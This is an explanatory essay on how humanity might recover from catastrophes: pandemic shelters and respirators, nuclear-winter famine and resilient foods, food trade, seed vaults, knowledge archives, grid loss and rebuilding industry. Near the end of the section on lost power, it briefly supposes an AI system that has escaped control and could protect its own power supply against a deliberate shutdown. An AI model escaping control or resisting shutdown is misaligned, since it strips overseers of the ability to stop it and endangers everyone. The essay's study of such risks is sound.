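### Would the shelters keep working?

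In an online debate about the design, one critic expected ordinary breakdowns to kill the occupants, such as a failed battery controller that let the pressure drop, a leaking seal between filter and duct, or a tear in the plastic. The designer replied that the air ducts run inside the room at a lower pressure than the room, so a leaking duct would draw in clean air. He would also use certified filter housings, tear-resistant fabrics, backup power and manual controls. He compared the shelters to lifeboats and thought it would be a success if 70% of them worked in a crisis.

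If three shelters in ten fail for everyday reasons, it makes little difference whether the filters fail in one shelter per hundred or one per thousand. The critic also asked how long the other 70% would last. If 30% of the remaining shelters failed every year, only 17 out of 100 would still work after five years. Those 17 would hold about 100 people, so a programme that aimed to keep 100 people alive for five years would need to start with about 100 shelters. It could afford that, but the survivors would then have to find each other across a hostile landscape.

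The critic had two more practical doubts. People carry billions of ordinary bacteria, so it would be hard to detect a few dangerous ones that had got in. And millions of occupants would need training in shelters and suits before the disaster, since distributing equipment afterwards might be chaotic. The designer answered that engineers have years to test the basic design, that occupants need to manage only simple repairs, and that governments could prepare factories in advance and build the shelters once a threat appeared. Building them that late would work only if the organism spread slowly, and the experts behind the RAND strategy expect very little warning. It also does little to answer the worry about training.

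A more basic objection is that the shelter protects people but not their food supply. Nick Talbot, the director of a British plant science institute, thinks a mirror bacterium could very probably infect some plants and that if major food crops were susceptible, the effect on them "would be devastating", according to The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*. The designer admits that food is the hardest problem. Stored food would last some years, and occupants could grow a few vegetables indoors for vitamins, but a society would need to produce its food in sealed buildings or factories. The designer doesn't think people could simply wait for the danger to pass. He says the shelters would keep people alive while others looked for a way to live outside again, and he hopes governments would protect enough skilled workers to keep electricity and other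 essential services running.

### Cheaper protection for many more people

Protection of 14 powers of ten is far more than anyone needs against most pathogens. The designer recommends protective equipment for wildfire pandemics and early detection for stealth pandemics, and does not think shelters are the right answer to either.

Respirators could do a great deal to contain a pandemic, which shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. American workplace rules assume that a well-fitted N95 respirator reduces the airborne particles its wearer inhales tenfold. If transmission falls by the same factor, and each case would otherwise infect three people, people would have to wear respirators in about 74% of their risky contacts to stop the spread. If each case would otherwise infect ten, they would have to wear them in every risky contact, which is impossible for families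 who eat and sleep in the same rooms.

Cleaner indoor air helps where people take their respirators off. Virus builds up in a room until it is removed as fast as the infected person breathes it out. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding filters that clean it another six times an hour cuts the level of virus to a quarter. If cleaner air halved transmission everywhere, the share of contacts in which people need respirators would fall from 74% to 37% in the first example. That figure is optimistic because clean air does less at close range. Unlike respirators, cleaner air works even when nobody has noticed an outbreak, so it is one of the few measures that slow a stealth pandemic before its discovery.

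A stock of reusable respirators would also be far cheaper than shelters. Assuming a round price of $50 each, the cost of one shelter place would buy about 150. Respirators would keep nurses, farmers and power workers at their jobs, so a country that had enough could come through a pandemic with its institutions working. That would reduce both the number of deaths and the share of its prospects that humanity loses in a catastrophe from which it recovers.

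How well other defences work against a stealth pathogen depends on how early it is detected. The Nucleic Acid Observatory is a project to find new pathogens through their genetic material, without waiting for patients with unusual symptoms. Current American proposals emphasize detection. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to proposed continuous monitoring systems, using the failures during COVID-19 as its test case. A RAND report of August 2026 includes detection among nine measures against biological attacks planned with the help of AI. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the report also presents preparedness as a deterrent, since an attacker has less reason to release a disease that a country can stop. If preparation deters attacks, it would make catastrophes less likely as well as easier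 to recover from.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that existing tools might miss mirror bacteria. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect them. A working method would help most if it found contamination while the bacteria were still confined to a laboratory or a small area.

### How much of the risk could become recoverable?

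Wildfire pandemics probably contribute little permanent risk, because remote countries and people with good equipment would survive in large numbers. By Beckstead's test, a shelter adds almost nothing against them. Shelters could help most against stealth pandemics, though their success depends on whether someone discovers the pandemic while most people are still healthy. Against an organism that persists outdoors, shelters might save a small population for a few years, but recovery would need a new way to grow food and perhaps a way to clear the organism from the land.

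No published estimate divides the permanent risk from engineered pathogens by type, so this example uses invented shares of 20% for wildfire pandemics, 50% for stealth pandemics and 30% for persistent organisms. If preparation made 80% of the permanent wildfire cases recoverable, 50% of the stealth cases and 10% of the persistent ones, it would remove 44% of the permanent risk. If detection mostly failed, so that only 10% of the stealth cases became recoverable, it would remove 24%. On Ord's estimate of the danger from engineered pandemics, and with AI risk falling by 10% a year, removing 44% would lengthen the best wait before building superintelligence by a little under two years, and removing 24% would lengthen it by about eleven months.

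WHO puts the ability to create mirror bacteria at least a decade away, so a short delay to advanced AI would add almost nothing to this risk. But the 23-year wait in Binder's example would extend well into the period when someone might be able to make them. By then, most of the protection would have to come from treaties and funding rules, because a plastic room and a year of food would not restore harvests.

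## Could people be fed if the sun were dimmed for years?

The world's stores of grain, sugar, oilseeds and vegetable oil hold enough calories to feed everyone for about a year, but a large nuclear war might ruin harvests for ten years. How many people survived would depend on who had access to those stores, how long the stores lasted, and how soon people could produce food that needs little sunlight.

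### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city starts many fires at once. If there is enough to burn, they can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends up a single column of hot smoke. The effect on the climate depends on how high the smoke rises. Rain and snow remove most particles from the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within about a week. The stratosphere, which begins 7 to 20 km up, has hardly any rain, so particles stay there for years and spread around the world.

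Soot can also climb by itself, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives the example of smoke from Australia's wildfires, which climbed from 14 to 30 km between January and March 2020.

In the worst case that climate modellers usually consider, Russia and the United States fight a war in which 4,400 warheads set cities on fire and 150 million tonnes of soot reach the stratosphere. According to *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024), by the end of the second year the world's croplands would be about 16 °C colder and would receive 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain. The ground would freeze in much of the temperate zone, and most of the remaining harvest would come from the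 tropics. Governments that feared hunger at home would probably ban food exports, so countries that depend on imported food would go hungry too.

A very large eruption dims the sun with sulphate droplets, which form from sulphur dioxide and reflect sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it. Sulphate therefore heats the air less and doesn't climb as soot does. It usually falls out within one to several years, while a severe nuclear winter could last 10 to 15. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 caused much milder cooling than any of these wars would, but crops still failed in New England, and farmers sold livestock they could no longer feed.

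The difference in duration affects how far food stores would go. If governments spread the world's stores over three years, each person would get about 650 kilocalories a day, nearly a third of what people need. Over ten years, each person would get about 200. An eruption also leaves most of the world's ports, factories and governments intact, so trade is more likely to continue.

### How much soot would rise?

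Every famine estimate for a nuclear war starts from an assumed amount of soot, and scientists disagree about that amount. At the request of the US Congress, a National Academies committee reviewed the evidence and set out the unknowns in sequence: how many warheads would hit cities, how much of each city would burn, how much of the smoke would be soot, how high it would rise, and how much would rain out on the way up. The uncertainty grows with each step. The National Academies consider it especially large for the fires, because modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War. Fires varied even then, and the one in Nagasaki in 1945 covered about a quarter of the area of the one in Hiroshima. The committee did no modelling of its own and didn't estimate how severe a winter any particular war would cause.

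In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues simulated individual smoke plumes and fed the results into a climate model. The effect on climate depended heavily on how much fuel burned. With 10 kg of burned fuel per square metre of city, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate did not change. With 160 kg per square metre, and 100 such fires burning at once as intensely as the great firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the Earth cooled.

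In 2018, a group at Los Alamos simulated a city fire after a nuclear explosion and found little risk of a nuclear winter. Critics replied that the group had modelled a moving line of fire in a suburb, which burns less fiercely than a dense city alight everywhere at once, and had left moisture out of the plume. Condensing water vapour releases heat that can lift smoke several kilometres higher, but it also makes rain, which washes out an unknown share of the soot.

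The worst case probably assumes too many warheads as well. The committee's largest war scenario uses 2,000, because the committee thinks countries would be more likely to fire about half their arsenals than all of them. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 70 million tonnes, and less if many hit missile silos and airfields instead of cities.

Newer simulations suggest that even a small nuclear war could do serious harm. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation in which a limited exchange cools the Northern Hemisphere by about 1 °C in the first year, Russia by about 5 °C and the United States by about 4 °C. The disruption lasts roughly six years and is enough to damage harvests in Russia and the United States, two of the largest grain exporters.

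### Who would starve?

Lili Xia and colleagues published the best-known famine estimate in *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran a climate model for six amounts of soot and used the results to simulate maize, rice, soya beans, spring wheat and marine fish. From these they calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war. The table gives four of the six cases.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year 2 |
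|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The three smaller cases are wars between India and Pakistan. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the world's harvest of the four crops falls by 7% in the first five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes it falls by up to half, and with 150 million by about nine-tenths.

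Several assumptions raise the estimated death tolls. No country trades food, people eat all the stored food in the first year, and farmers keep planting the same crops in the same places. People eat only half of the grain and other food now fed to livestock. Xia and colleagues also calculated food needs as if nobody had died in the war. Other assumptions lower the estimates. Each government divides its food so that as many people as possible get 1,911 kilocalories a day and the rest get nothing, which no real government would do so precisely. Farmers still have fuel, fertiliser and machinery, and stronger ultraviolet light doesn't harm the crops.

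Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and divided the food equally across the world. With 150 million tonnes, the harvest would be too small to feed everyone however it was divided, and most people would need food from another source. Australia is the main exception, because without trade wheat would make up almost half of its diet, and its wheat would grow nearly as well in the cold, or even better. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. This supports using both countries as refuges, although many hungry people would probably try to reach them.

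### Food that animals and engines now get

Farmers already grow far more calories than people eat. Crops supply about 5,500 kilocalories per person per day, and a person needs about 2,100. Of the difference, livestock eat about 2,000 kilocalories that people could have eaten, and fuel makers use about 800. Producing one calorie of eggs or dairy takes about six calories of this feed, and producing one calorie of beef in the United States takes more than 30.

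The quickest way to get more food in a famine is to stop feeding crops to animals. Rivers and colleagues assume that high prices would end the feeding of human-edible food to animals within a year and the use of crops for fuel within six months. But feeding animals as usual for that year would use about 740,000 kilocalories per person, almost as much as the world has in storage. In their stricter scenario, governments immediately halt the breeding of all animals except those kept for milk, and no edible food goes to animals or engines while people are short of it. Slaughterhouses could work only about 10% faster than now, so herds would take time to shrink.

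Some animals would still be worth keeping. Cows can turn grass and straw, which people can't eat, into milk at about 400 kilocalories per kilogram of feed, compared with 22 for beef. Rivers and colleagues also expect that the share of food lost after harvest would fall from 24–29% to 6–10% if prices tripled.

Rationing doesn't increase the food supply, but it saves food for the coldest years. During the Second World War, British farmers switched from cash crops and livestock to staples, and the government introduced rationing and price controls. The poorest people had better access to food than before the war. However, Britain still imported a lot of food, and people expected the war to end.

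### Food that needs little sun

Five new sources of food could supplement the remaining harvest. Rivers and colleagues chose them because they are cheap enough and quick enough to expand.

Cold-tolerant crops such as wheat, potatoes, rapeseed and sugar beet could replace maize, rice and soya beans in the tropics, which would be much colder. Rivers and colleagues assume that farmers start planting these crops after two months and that the switch affects harvests after ten. On those assumptions, it would raise the world's harvest in the coldest year from 11% to 17% of normal. The main bottlenecks are fertiliser, farmers who know the crops and above all seed, because potatoes would have to expand from 1.7% to 14% of the world's food cropland. Farmers plant roughly two tonnes of seed potatoes per hectare, so planting the extra land would use well over half of the world's normal potato harvest.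 Growing that much seed would probably take several seasons.

Simple greenhouses, made of plastic sheeting over a frame, let in less light but keep crops about 3.5 °C warmer. Rivers and colleagues calculate that they would raise yields by about 44% where it is warm enough to grow anything. They assume that construction starts after two months and that the greenhouses eventually cover 190 million hectares, about the area of Mexico. The materials are ordinary, but the food would be expensive, so the main limit may be how many people can afford it.

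Some species of seaweed grow well in cold, dim water, and they would grow faster after a severe nuclear war because stronger ocean mixing would bring up nutrients from the deep. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), Jehn and colleagues found that farms in tropical seas could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within 9 to 14 months. People could eat far less than that. Rivers and colleagues cap seaweed at 10% of the diet because of its iodine and because it is hard to digest, and the rest would go to animals and fuel. Rope would limit how fast farms could be built. At the pace Rivers and colleagues assume, farms would cover an area about the size of France after nine months. Building them would take 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, about 300 times what factories made in 2016, though the world already makes enough of the plastic.

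**Sugar from plant fibre.** Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, long chains of sugar that people can't digest. Factories can break the chains apart, and paper mills already have much of the equipment for handling wood. Rivers and colleagues model converting two-thirds of the world's paper mills, starting after two months. The sugar would come early and provide energy but no protein. Most mills are in countries with large forests, so a country without mills would depend on trade.

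**Protein from microbes.** Some bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas. They can be grown in tanks and dried into a protein-rich powder, which companies can already use in fish feed. Making it would need gas, electricity and large new factories, and it would come more slowly than sugar. Rivers and colleagues assume construction stops after 33 months, because a factory finished later would have too few years of famine left to repay its cost.

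The factory foods would help cold, industrial countries most, while seaweed, greenhouses and new crops would do more for the tropics. The review *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (2025) treats a loss of infrastructure as a separate kind of food disaster. If a war both dimmed the sun and destroyed power grids, the cold countries would lose the foods that would help them most.

### A budget for the worst case

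The rough budget below shows how these sources fit together with 150 million tonnes of soot. It uses the inputs of Rivers and colleagues, treats the world as one country and assumes that 8% of food is wasted. Rivers and colleagues give totals for the whole diet, so two of the rows are what remains after subtracting the others. The figures are averages over the first 53 months, when food is scarcest.

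| Source | Kilocalories per person per day | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving harvest, at its lowest | 560 | the start |
| World stores, spread over 53 months | 440 | the start |
| Meat, milk, fish and the better harvests of milder months | 450 | the start |
| **Total without new foods** | **1,450** | |
| Cold-tolerant crops | 350 | month 10 |
| Seaweed | up to 210 | about months 9 to 14 |
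| Greenhouses, sugar from fibre and microbial protein | 280 | building starts after month 2 |
| **Total with new foods** | **2,290** | |

The averages don't show how much the stores would shrink early on. If everyone eats 2,100 kilocalories a day from the start, the harvest, animals and fish provide about 1,010, and the stores have to provide the other 1,090. After ten months, nearly half of the stores are gone. If governments then spread the rest over the next 43 months, the stores supply about 290 a day, and the new foods have to supply about 800.

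That is close to the 840 in the table, so there is little room for delay. If the new foods came six months later, they would have to supply about 930 a day. If they came a year later, the stores would run out at about month 22, just as the first of the new foods arrived. With a smaller ration of 1,900 kilocalories a day, the stores would last about 26 months.

The budget assumes that governments start rationing immediately, which would mean acting before shelves were empty and before anyone knew how long the cold would last.

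### What happens if trade stops

A single world budget also assumes that food can cross borders. Rivers and colleagues ran their model with and without trade. The table shows the share of the world's people who could get a full ration if everyone else got nothing.

| Measures (each row adds to the one above) | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; feed and fuel crops stop within a year | 29% | 52% |
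| Rationing, and people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| New foods | 68% | 109% |

Trade would help about as much as all five new foods together. With trade and careful use of existing food, 69% of people could eat, compared with 68% with every new food but no trade. Only the two together could feed everyone. Trade helps because surpluses and shortages would fall in different places. Coastal countries could soon grow more seaweed than their people could eat, while countries such as Nigeria would run short of stored grain before any new food arrived.

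Past behaviour suggests that food trade would shrink when people needed it most. Governments banned exports of rice in 2007 and 2008, and of various foods in 2020 and 2022, when shortfalls were far smaller than those a dimmed sun would cause. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled trade in wheat, maize, soya beans and rice, which provide about 60% of the calories people eat. They found that soot from a major war between India and Pakistan could cut many countries' food imports by 50 to 100%, even if no government banned exports, because some of the biggest exporters, such as the United States and Russia, are among the places that would cool most.

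Rivers and colleagues argue that preparation would make trade more likely, since a government that expects to feed its own people has less reason to keep all its food. Preparation could also make exports more attractive, if a country with surplus seaweed now expected grain in return later. Both effects are plausible, but neither has a precedent on this scale, and countries that had just fought a nuclear war would be unlikely trading partners.

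### What nobody has tried

Most of the Rivers team work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which funded the study and develops these foods. The team calls its analysis a best-case response and treats the shares in the table as upper bounds on how many people would survive. For the higher figures, it also assumes that governments have already spent $30 million to $300 million on research and pilot plants.

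The computer model sets how much people eat from each source in every month for ten years, using full information about when each harvest will fail and how long the cold will last. Officials would have to guess both, and they would empty the stores too early if they planned for two years of cold and it lasted longer. The model also assumes that any amount of dried or salted meat can be stored for any length of time.

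The model leaves out damage to power grids, railways and ports, as well as fuel shortages, continuing war, food riots and migration. Modern farming depends on fertiliser, seeds and pesticides from abroad, and greenhouses, paper mills and protein factories depend on industry. Drying seaweed in a cold, humid climate is also an unsolved problem.

Ultraviolet light could make the new crops less productive than Rivers and colleagues expect, because soot in the stratosphere destroys the ozone that shields plants from it. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, a conference paper by Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), reports simulations in which a small war in the tropics does more damage to ozone than a large one farther from the equator. Little research exists on how extra ultraviolet light would affect crops in a nuclear winter.

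Even if the world produced enough food, many people might not get it. In 2020 more than 700 million people were undernourished, although farmers grew enough for everyone. Food prices would rise many times over after a nuclear war, and poor families could starve even where food was available. Wartime Britain shows that a working government can prevent this within one country, but there is no comparable example for the whole world.

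### Which governments have plans?

Governments have prepared mostly for shorter interruptions. Finland and Switzerland keep enough emergency grain to last for months, and Norway began rebuilding its reserve in 2024. These reserves are meant for blockades, wars and poor harvests. In the budget above, a nine-month national grain reserve would cover only part of the wait for new foods, though it would help a country whose neighbours had stopped supplying it.

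The United States has gone further on paper. In December 2022 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and supervolcanoes, and to plan how to provide civilians with food and other basic needs. A useful plan would also have to settle questions such as who can order farmers to stop feeding grain to cattle, which paper mills could make sugar, and where the seed potatoes would come from. Rivers and colleagues warn that without laws passed in advance, governments might not manage to feed people before animals in the first year, because farmers and fuel makers would still profit from using the grain.

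The 2025 review describes global catastrophic risks as severely neglected by governments. Rivers and colleagues urge officials to write plans for a dimmed sun like those for tsunamis and nuclear accidents. Such plans would probably be most useful in countries that stay out of the war and still have harvests. Australia and Argentina could produce surpluses after a large war, so their export rules might affect more people than any factory would.

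### Lives saved and collapse prevented

Even if governments did nothing, the 15% of people who survived would number about 1.2 billion, roughly the world's population in 1850. Many would live in countries that had kept their schools, farms and governments. Famine alone is therefore unlikely to cause human extinction, so the main benefit of resilient food is saving lives.

Feeding people could also prevent some permanent losses. Hungry states might fight over land and fish, and their governments might fall or turn into lasting dictatorships. In the worst case, Xia and colleagues estimate that China, Russia and the United States would each lose about 99% of their food calories. These countries have much of the world's AI expertise, so countries with fewer researchers might make the next attempt at advanced AI. If food kept institutions working, the recovered world would be more like the present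 one.

A calculation with partly invented figures suggests that the two benefits differ greatly in size. Nuclear experts in the forecasting tournament put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%. Suppose that one in ten such catastrophes caused the worst winter and that trade stopped. New foods would then feed an extra 17% of humanity, about 1.3 billion people, so preparing these foods would save about 10 million lives in expectation. Suppose also that humanity would fail to recover from such a winter one time in ten, and that new foods would halve that chance. They would then lower the annual permanent hazard by about 0.0005 percentage points, which would lengthen the best wait in Binder's example by less than three weeks.

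Researchers more worried about collapse would choose larger figures. If half of such winters ended in permanent ruin and new foods cut that share to one in ten, the best wait before advanced AI would grow by about five months.

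## Could survivors rebuild knowledge and industry?

Food would keep survivors alive, but an industrial society also needs seeds, tools, fuel, institutions that let strangers work together, and people who know how to make things. Know-how is the hardest to store because people learn much of it only by doing.

### Why a library is not enough

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and can't fully put into words. In 1784 the English ironmaster Henry Cort patented puddling, which turned brittle cast iron into tough wrought iron in a coal-fired furnace. A worker called a puddler stirred the molten iron with a long bar while its carbon burned off. Losing carbon raised the iron's melting point, so it thickened into a paste, which the puddler gathered into balls for hammering. If he stopped too early, the iron stayed brittle, and if he carried on too long, he burned away good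 metal. He had no thermometer or chemical test, so he judged when to stop by the colour of the flame and the drag on his bar. Anyone could read Cort's patent, but French ironmasters who adopted the process after the Napoleonic Wars hired British puddlers to teach their workers.

Such skills disappear when nobody practises them. Suppose a catastrophe killed all but one person in a thousand, at random, leaving about eight million people. A trade with 100,000 practitioners today would have about 100 left, scattered across the world. A trade with 1,000 would have one left on average, and a 37% chance of having none. A disaster that spared a whole region would do much less harm, because people there could keep working and training apprentices. They would still lack any trade that nobody in the region had practised.

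After about fifty years without practice, almost everyone who had learned a skill would be dead. Books can't replace teachers, but they could help later generations recover the skill faster. For example, someone who has read that stirred iron thickens as it loses carbon can skip most of Cort's search.

### Seeds in an Arctic mountain

The best-known store that survivors might use is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008 on an Arctic archipelago. *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (Asdal, 2025) traces the idea to 1984, when the Nordic countries' genebank began keeping spare seeds in an abandoned coal mine on Svalbard. Genebanks keep seeds for plant breeders, and they store extra copies in the vault in case they lose their own to war, accident or lack of money. Each genebank still owns the seeds it deposits, and only it can ask for them back.

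*Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food, 2026) reports that the vault held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026. Genebanks added more than 16,000 in October, including Ukraine's first deposit since 2022, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026). Machines keep the seeds at −18 °C. If the power failed, the frozen ground would keep them between −3 and −5 °C, which is warmer than genebanks recommend. Heavy rain got into the entrance tunnel in 2016 but didn't reach the seeds, and Norway has since built a watertight tunnel.

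Crop Trust's *Frequently asked questions about the Svalbard Global Seed Vault* gives the seeds' lifespan as decades, centuries or in some cases thousands of years. NordGen, the Nordic organisation that handles the seeds, is more cautious in its *Annual Progress Report 2025*, and expects that genebanks will eventually have to replace ageing samples. After a global collapse, nobody would be sending replacements. NordGen has set up a 100-year experiment to measure how well seeds keep in the vault, and will test the first ones in 2030.

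The only large withdrawal from the Svalbard seed vault so far followed the war in Syria. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept a major collection of wheat, barley, chickpeas and lentils near Aleppo. It deposited 116,476 samples in Svalbard between 2008 and 2014, and took them all back in 2015, 2017 and 2019 to start new genebanks in Lebanon and Morocco. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019) reports that the seeds from the first two withdrawals germinated well. Copies elsewhere helped ICARDA limit its losses to 1,657 of the 141,052 samples it had held in Syria, according to Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020).

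Retrieving the seeds took much less time than regrowing them. ICARDA has regrown more than 30,000 samples a year since 2016 and expects to continue until at least 2030. The work requires irrigation, threshing, drying and disease testing, and Nature Asia reports that experienced staff moved from Aleppo to Lebanon to do it. At ICARDA's pace, regrowing everything in the vault would take about 47 years. The Syrian case is good evidence that the vault can restore a lost collection, but ICARDA had aircraft, money and two peaceful host countries, which survivors of a catastrophe might lack.

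Survivors would need ships to reach the seed vault on Svalbard. They would find it easily, because the Norwegian government put mirrors and reflective steel on the entrance that make it visible from far away. They would then have to break into the vault, which usually has no staff. Each sample holds only about 500 seeds. If each wheat seed yielded 30, three harvests would produce about 13 million seeds from one sample, enough to sow three or four hectares.

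Most survivors would have a better source of seed nearby, in barns and grain stores. The vault would help if disease or a colder climate ruined farmers' varieties, since breeders could search it for hardier ones. It would help a surviving country with plant breeders sooner than a band of foragers. It holds only seeds that survive drying and freezing, so it can't preserve rubber trees, which an industrial society might need.

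### Archives for distant readers

Several projects store knowledge on materials meant to outlast ordinary paper. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes the Arctic Code Vault, 188 reels of film that the code-hosting company keeps in a disused coal mine in Svalbard. Martin Kunze, an Austrian ceramicist, founded Memory of Mankind, which stores ceramic tablets in a salt mine for readers a million years from now, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Ceramic tablets may help preserve the world's knowledge for future generations*. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, etches pages onto thin nickel sheets and sends them to the Moon. Blocks and Files reports that the foundation regards its work as a contingency plan for humanity.

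Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) is a guide to rebuilding after a collapse, published as an ordinary book. The table compares it with the three archives.

| Store | Contents | Medium and expected life | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Code Vault | Public software code from February 2020, Wikipedia, works on computers and the technology behind them | Photographic film; 500 to 1,000 years | Access to a mine 250 metres inside an Arctic mountain, and a scanner and computer for most reels |
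| Memory of Mankind | Books, newspaper articles, personal stories | Ceramic; up to a million years | Satellite mapping, geology and seismic equipment to find it |
| Arch Mission libraries | Wikipedia, language records, art, a magician's secrets | Nickel; 50 million years or more on the Moon | A spacecraft or access to a site on Earth, a microscope, and a computer for most pages |
| *The Knowledge* | Farming, basic chemicals, metals, medicine, power, communication | Paper; decades to centuries | A surviving copy and the ability to read it |

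The archives' makers estimate their lifetimes from tests of materials. For instance, GitHub's *Our Approach* gives 500 years under an international standard and about 1,000 in simulated ageing. Accidents may matter more than ageing. Arch Mission's first lunar library travelled on an Israeli lander that crashed in 2019. The Arch Mission Foundation believes the library is intact, while Blocks and Files calls it a probable write-off. Another was lost in January 2024, when its lander failed and burned up in Earth's atmosphere. A third landed safely the next month. The foundation has also put archives in a Hawaiian lava tube and an underground site in Switzerland, which survivors would have a better chance of reaching.

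Memory of Mankind (MOM) is designed to be found only by a society that has already recovered, so it would not help survivors rebuild. *How can MOM ever be discovered in the future* explains that the archive should stay hidden until its finders know at least about as much as people today. Contributors receive small ceramic tokens that show where the archive is. To read one, a finder has to reconstruct old coastlines, use coordinates as precise as those from satellites, and date the token by the faint light that fired clay gives off when reheated.

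The others are easier to read, but still difficult. According to *'Lunar Library' Aims to Preserve Humanity's History On the Moon (Wikipedia, Too)*, a microscope that magnifies 1,000 times is enough for the nickel pages. But StorageNewsletter (2023) reports that the library that burned up in 2024 had only tens of thousands of pages in that form and 60 million as digital data, so a reader without a computer could have read perhaps one page in a thousand. GitHub did include a reel that people can read without decoding, the Tech Tree, which covers the technologies needed to make and use computers. It consists almost entirely of existing works, and Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree* quotes GitHub's description of it as "not so much a guide as a collection".

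Of the four, only Dartnell's book starts from the position survivors would be in. It explains which historical steps they could skip and treats the scientific method as one of the tools to preserve. One paperback can't teach all of chemistry or medicine, and it doesn't solve the problem of tacit knowledge. Ordinary libraries hold far more, in thousands of places, and most disasters would spare many of them. The danger to books comes later, when roofs leak, people burn paper for heat, and fewer children learn to read. Much recent technical knowledge exists only online and would be lost soon after the power failed.

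### If the power went off and stayed off

A solar storm or a cyberattack could stop industry without dimming the sun or, at first, killing many people. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, treats this as a separate catastrophe. A strong solar storm drives currents through long power lines and can destroy the large transformers connected to them. The Carrington event of 1859 damaged telegraph lines, the only electrical network of its day. A similar storm might disable about a tenth of the world's electricity and industry, and there is evidence of two much stronger storms in the past 2,000 years. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground could also disable electrical equipment across part of a continent. An extreme pandemic could stop industry indirectly if too few people came to work.

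Grid repairs would be slow because manufacturers build large transformers to order, which takes months or years. In 2013 gunmen damaged 17 of them at one Californian substation, and repairs took about a month even though the rest of the country was working normally. If every grid failed at once, the factories that make transformers would have no power, and neither would the mines and oil wells that supply them.

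Survivors would face famine first, since modern harvests depend on factory-made fertiliser and on fuel. Denkenberger and colleagues calculate that farming without industry could still yield about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare, enough to feed everyone. On the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, that would provide about 2,500 kilocalories per person per day, only about 400 more than people need, before subtracting seed and losses to pests. People would also have to eat crops that now go to animals, and move food without lorries.

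The proposed preparations replace machines with older methods:

- Farmers would plant more peas, beans and other legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil, and spread ash from burned wood.
- Animals would pull ploughs and carts, and workshops would convert ships to sail.
- Some engines could run on wood gas, which forms when wood gets hot with too little air to burn fully. Hundreds of thousands of vehicles in Europe ran on it during the Second World War.
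- A network of protected shortwave radios, which can reach across oceans without cables or satellites, would tell people that there was a plan and let governments coordinate.

Each of these measures needs something that takes time to produce. Rich countries have few working oxen or people who can drive them. Blacksmiths could make hand tools from scrap, but only if enough people knew the craft. Stockpiling industrial goods would cost far more than planning. Denkenberger and colleagues describe many of the measures as theoretical and say they need experiments. Two of the researchers also belong to the group that promotes such work, which is another reason to run the experiments before relying on the calculation. The radios are the easiest measure to test, and one of the few that would be almost impossible to arrange after a disaster.

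These preparations could also make it easier to stop an AI system that had escaped control. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately shut down the world's electricity to do this. A government that could feed its people without power would find that decision easier, though the shutdown might not work if the system could protect its own power supply.

### Could there be a second industrial revolution?

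The most common reason to doubt that survivors could rebuild industry is that people have already burned the easily reached fossil fuels that powered the first industrial revolution. This is largely true of oil, which now often comes from deep wells or from under the sea, but less true of coal. Large open-pit mines in the United States, Australia and elsewhere have coal close to the surface, and the world's known reserves would last over a century at present rates of use. But some pits would flood without pumps, and many survivors would live far from any mine.

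Charcoal could replace some of the coal. Suppose a hectare of managed woodland yields 1.25 tonnes of charcoal a year, and smelting a tonne of iron takes one tonne of charcoal. A billion people each using 100 kg of new iron a year, about what Britain made per person in 1850, would need 80 million hectares of woodland, or 2% of the world's forests. Making as much iron from ore as the world does now would take about a quarter of the world's forests. Wood could therefore support an early industrial society but hardly one like today's, which would need hydropower, surviving coal or another energy source.

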